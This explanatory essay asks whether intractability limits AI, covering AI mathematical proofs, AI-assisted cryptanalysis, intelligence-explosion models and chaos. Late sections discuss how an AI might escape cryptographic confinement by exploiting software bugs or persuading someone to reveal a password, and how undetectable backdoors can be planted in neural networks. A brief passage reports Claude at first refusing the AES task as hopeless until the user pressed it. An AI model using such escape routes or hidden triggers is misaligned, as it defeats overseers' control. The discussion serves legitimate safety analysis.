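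On 23 November Anthropic released a 70-page proof by Claude that VP and VNP differ, with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on the number of operations for the permanent:

Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

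Here c is a positive constant, which can differ between the two, and log is the natural logarithm. Anthropic's bound equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). This exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, as the conjecture requires. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon proved a stronger bound, in which the exponent grows almost as fast as log n. The results hold except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. There plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

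These bounds are of little use for tables of practical size. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 table would be about 500,000 operations, fewer than the million entries in the table. The bounds also apply only to exact values, so they don't affect methods for approximating the permanent. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that a randomised program can approximate the permanent of any table without negative entries as closely as the user likes, in polynomial time.

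### The matrix multiplication exponent

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power for which computers can multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^ω steps. The method taught in schools takes n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix takes n^(log₂ 7) steps, or about n^2.81. ω cannot be lower than 2 because the answer alone has n² entries, and many theorists were confident that it would turn out to be exactly 2.

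OpenAI's model proved in October that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the lower bound the bigger shock. He had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every faster algorithm, rather than finding one.

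The lower bound doesn't constrain existing software. Programs that multiply matrices, including those that run neural networks, use the schoolbook method or sometimes Strassen's, both of which have exponents well above 9/4.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI's October results brought a solution no closer, and that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Anthropic's paper on VP and VNP also notes that P versus NP is unsolved. On 28 November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished breakthroughs but still treated the problem as unsolved.

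The refutation of ETH is weak evidence that P equals NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need a running time of 2 raised to a power that grows only like log n, while in the new algorithms that power grows almost as fast as n. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP. After the matrix multiplication result, he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was near.

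A proof that P and NP differ would remove the condition "unless P equals NP" from thousands of theorems. Those theorems would still apply only to the worst case, so the proof would not make industrial formulas harder to solve or show that any cipher is secure.

A proof that P equals NP could matter much more, but only if it came with a practical algorithm. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find proofs of length n in about n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A satisfiability algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would also settle P versus NP, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ steps for a formula with 100 variables, far more than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments would take.

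## Has cryptography, where hardness is built in, held against AI?

Cryptography is the strongest test of intractability arguments because its designers look for hard problems. Proteins and weather contain regularities that a machine can learn, but a cryptographer picks each secret at random and tries to leave no pattern. An approximate answer is also useless to an attacker, since a key with one wrong bit normally decrypts nothing.

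Most widely used systems have held, as far as is publicly known. But in 2026 AI helped break one proposed standard and made attacks on an outdated form of RSA, a common encryption scheme, easier. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some current cryptography, but withheld the details.

### Hard on average

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. Each user picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it requires p and q. Multiplying p and q is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from N. A large enough quantum computer could, but nobody has built one.

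Many numbers are easy to factor. Half of all whole numbers are even, for example. RSA software therefore picks p and q at random from very large primes. The scheme is secure only if, for every fast method A,

Pr[A(N) = p or q] is negligible

The probability is over the random choice of p and q, and "negligible" means the probability shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of N. This is average-case hardness. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard in this sense, so confidence in RSA comes from decades of failed attempts to find a fast method.

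### What it costs to factor a number

The simplest method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root of N. For a 2,048-bit N, which has 617 digits, that means about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. Better methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. Here is how this works for 1,649:

1. Square some numbers just above the square root of 1,649 and subtract 1,649. For 41 this leaves 32, and for 43 it leaves 200.
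2. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80².
3. The product of 41 and 43 is 1,763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² have the same remainder, and 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194.
4. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

With large numbers, most of the work goes into finding remainders made up of small primes, which are easy to combine into squares. The number field sieve is an advanced version of this idea and, according to *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, the fastest publicly known method for very large numbers. It takes roughly

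exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. For 2,048 bits this is about 10³⁵, far fewer than 10³⁰⁸ but still far too many. Until recently the formula depended on unproven assumptions. In November 2026 Google published AI-generated papers that prove the running time without them, which fed rumours that AI had broken RSA. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes a security executive's reply that the papers contain no faster attack.

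Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion but the owner's decryption work by only about eight. Users can therefore respond to better attacks with longer keys. Many systems used 512-bit keys until researchers factored a number of that size in 1999, and later moved to 1,024 bits. By 2020 the recommended minimum was 2,048 bits, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In the same article, computer scientist Nadia Heninger explains that researchers need regular factoring records to keep such recommendations up to date.

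### Forecasts and records

In August 1977 Martin Gardner published a challenge in his *Scientific American* column to decrypt a message by factoring a 129-digit number. Rivest had estimated that a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. About 600 volunteers with 1,600 computers factored it in April 1994, after eight months' work.

The inventors' own research paper gave a much better basis for a forecast. Its formula for the number of operations needed by the best method of the time gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ for 129 digits, which would take 23,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million operations a second. The 1994 team used a newer method and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ computer instructions. An instruction is not quite the same as one of the paper's operations, but the estimate of the work was roughly right. The estimate of 40 quadrillion years was too high by a factor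 of more than 10¹⁵.

People have also overestimated progress in factoring. In 2007 researchers factored a 307-digit number, and Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that they were closing in on 1,024-bit RSA keys, which have about 309 digits. But the number had a special form that made it much easier to factor than a random product of two primes. The table shows selected records for RSA challenge numbers, which have no such form. The dates from 2005 to 2020 come from LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*.

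| Digits | Bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 426 | April 1994 |
| 200 | 663 | May 2005 |
| 232 | 768 | December 2009 |
| 240 | 795 | December 2019 |
| 250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| 260 | 862 | September 2026 |
| 270 | 896 | September 2026 |

The engineer Eric Lu, who announced the 260-digit factorization, apparently did not use AI and joked that he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggests he may have tested random primes until one worked, but there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of the required length, so that cannot be right. The same article quotes an expert's estimate that the number should take about three times as much computing to factor as the 250-digit one, so Lu would not have needed a mathematical breakthrough.

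AI did contribute to the next record, 16 days later. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the formula above, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work, so a million of these GPUs would need around a million years.

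### HAWK and AES

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic announced a better attack in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

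HAWK's mathematics turned out to contain a symmetry that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. The discovery cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. It roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength, so users would need keys twice as long to regain the original security. The attack still takes exponential time, and breaking the larger versions remains impractical. But doubling the keys would have removed much of the scheme's appeal, and its designers withdrew it (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*).

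The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and recipient share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times as fast as earlier ones, but it does not break the full cipher and still requires the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

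Claude at first would not engage with the problem and made its own intractability argument, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, and after three more days' work it found the central idea. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key, whereas nobody can run the AES attack.

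### Older RSA keys

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the effort needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that forging signatures and factoring keys both take less effort, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5. The saving matters for old equipment that still uses 1,024-bit keys, but it is tiny compared with the billionfold gap in difficulty between 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys.

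Another team had forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 processor-core-years and a method from 2007. Schneier (2026) points out that the attack doesn't reveal the private key. It also works only on signatures without the formatting that software normally adds.

### The December disclosure

Two easily confused cryptographic announcements came within a few days of each other. In one, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie the main post-quantum standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, chose to resist quantum computers. One paper describes the theoretical quantum attack mentioned earlier, which applies to the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers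 say* (Martin, 2026). The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He also said there was no immediate threat, and the centre kept its 2030 target for moving the highest-priority systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

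Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

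The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research did not break 2,048-bit RSA (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026), but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed this. These curves protect many web connections, and their keys can be much shorter than RSA's because nobody had published an attack on them comparable to the number field sieve. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

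### Three ways a cipher can fail

A cipher can fail because a program learns to predict its secrets from examples, because its mathematics is weaker than people believed, or because someone implemented it badly.

As far as is publicly known, no neural network has learned from examples to break a full-strength modern cipher, which is consistent with the difficulty of learning from data that look random. Learning has worked only on weakened versions. In 2019 Aron Gohr used neural networks to improve attacks on a version of the small cipher Speck cut from 22 rounds to 11. Researchers at Meta later trained networks to recover secrets from small or simplified lattice problems.

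AI's notable results against cryptography have come from finding weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The model that attacked HAWK read the published research, reasoned about the design and tested its ideas by computer, rather than training on a large collection of keys. The December findings also concern mathematics, though the companies have not explained how they reached them.

Faulty implementations can undermine a cipher whose mathematics is sound. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes hundreds of real RSA keys that the security firm and a collaborator could factor quickly because they contained far too many zeros. These keys were generated incorrectly, so the results are not evidence about properly random keys. AI also finds implementation errors. Before its work on HAWK, Mythos had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries,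 the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data.

### Why hardness was a better guide here

Arguments from hardness have predicted the limits of machines better in cryptography than in biology or weather forecasting. No well-chosen 2,048-bit RSA key is publicly known to have been broken, and the formula for the number field sieve's running time gives a good estimate of the extra work each increase in key length requires. An attacker has to find the exact secret, and users can choose longer keys whenever attacks improve, whereas nobody can lengthen a protein to make its structure harder for AlphaFold to predict.

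But these forecasts depend on the best known attack, and someone can find a better one. New schemes are especially risky. During NIST's review, researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, in an hour on a laptop. Schemes like RSA and HAWK also must have structure, because the owner of the private key needs a shortcut that everyone else lacks. Random keys hide the owner's secret but not the public design, and an AI system can search that design for possible attacks without trying the keys one by one.

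Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, because engineers are already replacing older schemes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt". Minicrypt is the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which public-key encryption is impossible but people who already share a key can communicate securely, so ciphers like AES could survive.

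## Do intractability arguments put a ceiling on advanced AI?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Many arguments about the risks of AI depend on something like this, or at least on the idea that future systems could far outperform people at science and planning. Critics have replied that machine capability has a ceiling, citing the difficulty of designing better minds, NP-hardness, the computation needed to simulate matter, and chaos.

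Most of these critics have identified a real difficulty, but a ceiling on AI capability matters to the debate about risk only if it is close to what people can already do.

### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam accepted that people could one day build minds in software. But he argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself from human level to far beyond it, because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Even the fastest and least accurate approximations in chemistry take time proportional to the square of the system's size. He suggested that the work of designing a mind might likewise grow faster than the mind's intelligence.

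His original example, from 2014, assumes that designing a mind of level J takes J² units of work. If a mind of level 1 can do one unit in the time available, a mind of level 2 can do two. Solving J² = 2 gives J = √2, or about 1.41, so a level 2 AI can only design one about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be literally true, because the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent.

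Naam later revised his figures so that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it designs a successor 40% better than itself. The next gain is 19%, and together the gains eventually double the first AI's intelligence. He gives only the results, but a simple model reproduces them. Suppose designing an AI of level L takes L² units of work, and a designer's output is proportional to its level. A team at level 1 does 4 units of work and builds an AI of level 2. In the same time, that AI does 8 units, enough for level √8, or 2.83. Its successor does 11.3 units, enough for level 3.36. The levels approach 4 but never pass it.

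We can write this model for any exponent p as

(Jₙ₊₁)ᵖ = c × Jₙ

where Jₙ is the level of the nth mind and c measures the time and hardware available to each generation. If p is greater than 1, the levels approach a ceiling of

c^(1/(p − 1))

The table shows how the ceiling depends on p if the team has just enough resources to build an AI of level 2.

| Exponent p | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
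| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1 | none; the level doubles every generation |

Nobody has measured p for the design of minds, and Naam took the value 2 from chemistry. Judging by the table, he seems right that any value above 1 eventually stops the growth, but the ceiling could be anywhere from slightly above the first AI to thousands of times higher.

The ceiling also depends on c staying fixed. When p is 2, the ceiling equals c, so an AI with twice the hardware has a ceiling twice as high. If the hardware doubled with each generation, the level would also double each time, with no ceiling. Branwen considers fixed resources the weakest assumption in Naam's models. Naam had acknowledged in a follow-up post that his models left out general progress in hardware.

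Naam's best evidence comes from companies. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Each doubling took roughly the same time, so there was no explosion. This is a good reason to doubt a takeoff within days, but it doesn't support the model with p = 2 and fixed resources, in which progress would have levelled off. Chips kept improving partly because the industry kept adding researchers and equipment.

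### Newer models and the time each generation takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reviews how researchers now model the same question. A common starting point is

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

where A is the AI's capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r is below 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The modellers don't expect anything to become infinite. They use the formula to describe a period of growth that some other limit will end.

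One group of models treats A as the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed amount of hardware. In these models

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates, even though both numbers describe diminishing returns. Naam was right that returns diminish, but wrong to think this rules out a takeoff. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls the two outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle", and notes that in practice a singularity would turn into a fizzle as returns worsened.

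The 2026 paper adds a condition that favours the sceptics. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time to produce a new generation shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. Hertling, a novelist who replied to Naam, had made a rough estimate of that time. He imagined an AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours to train and test, and the AI can test only one at a time, a round of improvement takes 1.4 years.

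Hertling therefore agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, but still expected a dramatic change. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 in ten years and one in twenty years. The same AI could then run as thousands of copies, or much faster than a person thinks, even if there is a limit on how intelligent one mind can become.

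### How much a small advantage is worth

Branwen lists several further assumptions a sceptic needs in order to argue that AI will be harmless because some problems are hard. The AI must be able to solve problems only slightly larger than those people can solve, and must gain only slightly more from solving them. Those gains must stay small over time, and the combined gains of many AIs must also stay small.

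Extra computing power barely helps when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But a program that needs n² steps can handle a problem 1,000 times as large with a million times as much computing power.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes an argument about hardware similar to Naam's. According to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, he cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent.

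This fairly describes what faster hardware achieves with a given method, but AlphaFold's rapid progress came mainly from a new method and better use of data. A linear gain can also be large in practice. On the chess rating scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of a leading program in 2016. The difference gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

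His other examples also involve competition. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot from routes that are 1% shorter. Brains show diminishing returns too, since a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as clever by any obvious measure. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet.

Contests magnify small differences because the winner takes most of the reward, but many other tasks don't. For example, a slightly better estimate of a crystal's energy is usually only slightly more useful. Branwen's examples therefore show that a sceptic can't assume small advantages stay small, but not that every small advantage grows.

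### Is complexity still a useful guide?

Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what humans or AIs can do. One reader replied that this goes too far, because knowing that sorting a list takes about n log n steps is strong evidence that sorting is easy, and the exponential growth of exact quantum calculations is strong evidence that they are hard. The reader thought complexity was an especially good guide when it described the average case of an approximate problem rather than the worst case of an exact one. Another reader then withdrew an earlier claim that a complexity class is almost worthless as evidence.

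The objection is right that if exact reasoning over a large network of probabilities takes exponential time, no realistic amount of hardware will make it a practical basis for AI, and engineers should try other methods. But that is little evidence of how well those other methods will work.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, conjectured that the difficulty of finding a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck, on one of a vast number of planets, and engineers would have to copy the human brain instead of designing a mind from scratch.

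A commenter pointed out that an exponentially hard problem can still be easy at every size that matters. The author agreed that this left human-level AI possible. Like the AI-by-Learning theorem, the conjecture doesn't specify the problem size at which the difficulty begins. AI companies have since built general-purpose systems by training large networks on data, without first working out how the brain works.

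### Using hard problems as walls

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, wants the debate framed in terms of hardness instead of intelligence. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about superintelligence because "intelligence" has no exact definition, while hardness has one and applies to every possible program, however clever. He thinks people who propose extreme measures, such as nationalising the AI industry, should offer a theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

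Adams draws two conclusions about safety. The first is that engineers could use hard problems to confine AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to protect secrets. The second is that even if engineers don't, AIs will run into hard problems in ordinary work, just as people do, because the intractability results apply however smart the AIs are.

The conclusion about ordinary work is weak. Programs already solve two of his examples, the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability, at enormous sizes when the inputs come from maps or chip designs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, points out that a proof that P and NP differ would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a fast solution to every NP problem.

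Contrary to Adams, *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of short arguments about general AI, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. In the discussion below it, a reader suggests that combinatorial explosion might still be a soft limit, because intelligence eventually comes down to trying possibilities. The author replies that designing an engine or a processor would also involve a combinatorial explosion if engineers tried one design after another, but they understand enough to ignore nearly all the bad designs. The author calls this only weak evidence about future technologies, some of which may need much more trial and error.

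Confining an AI with cryptography is a better idea, because cryptography relies on average-case hardness. However, a cipher protects only against an attacker who tries to solve the mathematical problem. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency has got round encryption by intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. An AI might also persuade somebody to reveal a password that it couldn't calculate.

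Adams also wrote that serious people mostly don't worry about AI defeating cryptography. That claim has been harder to defend since the December 2026 disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. A computationally hard problem can be one good layer of protection, but people have to choose it well and secure everything around it.

### Designs that need a laboratory

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a superhuman mind could transform the world quickly just by thinking. He argued that new technology also requires experiments and construction, which greater intelligence would not speed up much.

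A computational physicist later made a more detailed argument, using the example of a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines properties such as the colour of an LED. The physicist compared two approximate methods for calculating it on the same supercomputer. For 100 electrons, the faster method takes one minute and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the faster method takes about two years and the more accurate one takes 19,000 years.

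The faster method often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. The slower one is usually much more accurate, but it is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No practical method guarantees an error below 1% for every material. Band gaps are also far simpler to predict than how a new medicine behaves in the body.

The physicist then considered a scenario in which an AI designs a dangerous new technology almost entirely by calculation and uses it before anyone can respond. The AI would have to make a series of predictions about systems far more complicated than a crystal and get nearly all of them right the first time. The physicist put the chance that at least one step is beyond practical calculation at over 99%, but presented this as a guess about one scenario, not as proof that every dangerous plan would fail. An AI that can't calculate an answer has to experiment, which takes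 time, leads to mistakes and gives people a chance to notice.

The intractability argument is strong against a plan that has to work the first time, but much weaker if the AI can test as it goes. Suppose a project has five steps, and an untested design for each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that all five work on the first attempt is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the AI can test each step before going on to the next, each takes ten attempts on average, so the whole project takes about 50.

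In materials science, many compounds that databases list as stable did not form as predicted in the laboratory, which supports the physicist's claim that calculation is not enough. A further problem with medicines is that much of the delay comes after the design is finished. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it.

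This limits AI's speed more than what it can eventually do. Better predictions reduce the number of experiments needed, and machines can run many of those that remain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't expect superior intelligence to solve every scientific problem within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. But he finds it equally implausible that such intelligence would add very little.

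People who worry about AI risk can accept all of this. Commenters on *10 quick takes about AGI* argue that a need for trial and error is no protection if an AI can carry out the trials. The physicist concludes that if dangerous projects need experiments, people can watch for those experiments.

Sometimes the obstacle is missing information. The physicist imagines an AI that learns from a note that a password is the name of somebody's first cat. The AI could study its conversations with the cat's owner indefinitely and still not find the name, because nothing in them depends on what the cat was called. It would have to ask or find a record.

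### Chaos and pinball

Chaos is a different kind of obstacle because extra computing power doesn't remove it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in almost every domain. They consider a mind that has unlimited computing power but still has to obey the laws of physics.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave a disk in different directions and drift apart before they reach the next. After N bounces, an initial error ε₀ in the ball's position has grown to at least

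ε₀ × (2L/R)ᴺ = ε₀ × 5ᴺ

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the ball's position, about the size of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can fix both the ball's position and its speed, so nobody can make the starting error much smaller.

As with the weather, better measurements extend the forecast only slowly. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about four bounces. Measuring a million times as precisely adds only eight or nine more.

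Heninger's mathematics is sound, and nobody in the LessWrong discussion seriously disputes it. Critics instead dispute his inference that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He concedes that professional players do very well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the chaotic part of the table. One critic in the discussion says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they get too tired to continue. The 12-bounce limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit the score.

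### Control in place of prediction

The physicist Freeman Dyson summarised the mathematician John von Neumann's view of the weather as "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The pinball table shows why control can be easier than prediction. Suppose a device measures the ball's position after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudges it back on course with the same precision. If the error grows about fivefold before the next correction, it reaches about half a millimetre, and then the device reduces it again. The device can therefore keep the ball on course indefinitely without atomic precision.

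Engineers already control unstable systems this way. In fusion experiments, fast magnetic controls confine hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically if left alone but stands upright if its support vibrates quickly enough.

To control a chaotic system, the controller has to act before the error grows too large, with enough force, and on something it can reach. A pinball player who may touch only the flippers can't use a magnet, and no one today can steer a hurricane. In a market or a war, other people react to each move and may try to undo it. Chaos could still limit an AI where it can't intervene quickly. In many other cases, the AI could choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable part, as commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggest.

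*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if the world is too chaotic for planning, humans should not be able to plan either. A defender of the chaos argument would have to show that people have already found almost all the useful regularities a better mind could find. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram similarly thinks that many processes have no shortcut, but that science advances by finding "pockets" of regularity among them. He suggests that bigger brains might be able to hold more of these pockets in mind.

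Some writers do think people are already near the limit in certain areas. Amodei has written that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance.

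Suppose the available evidence supports a 70% chance that a candidate will win. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22, so even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence can barely improve on the second forecaster. But if better polling justified a forecast of 95%, the expected error would fall to about 0.05. An AI might therefore gain more by collecting information than by reasoning better about what everybody already knows.

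Even where chaos limits prediction, people may not have reached the limit. Learned models have improved on the best physics-based weather forecasts, though chaos still restricts how far ahead they can predict. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but adds that intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems and that people are bad at many tasks that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

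### Proofs that checking an AI is hard

Intractability arguments can also support worries about AI, because some theorems suggest that nobody can verify that a system is safe. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of neural networks built from the function max(0, z) is NP-complete.

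These are also worst-case results, with the same gaps as the theorems about what AI can do. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can write a particular program so that it can be proved correct. Verification tools have also proved properties of small networks. Anyone who rejects NP-hardness as a limit on AI's abilities can't consistently treat it as proof that AI is impossible to check.

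The worst case may matter more here than in protein folding, because a system that hides its behaviour resembles an adversary. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a secret trigger in a network, and no efficient test of the network's answers will detect it. This result rests on average-case hardness, so it is much stronger than a proof of NP-completeness. But it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers, only that someone can plant them deliberately.
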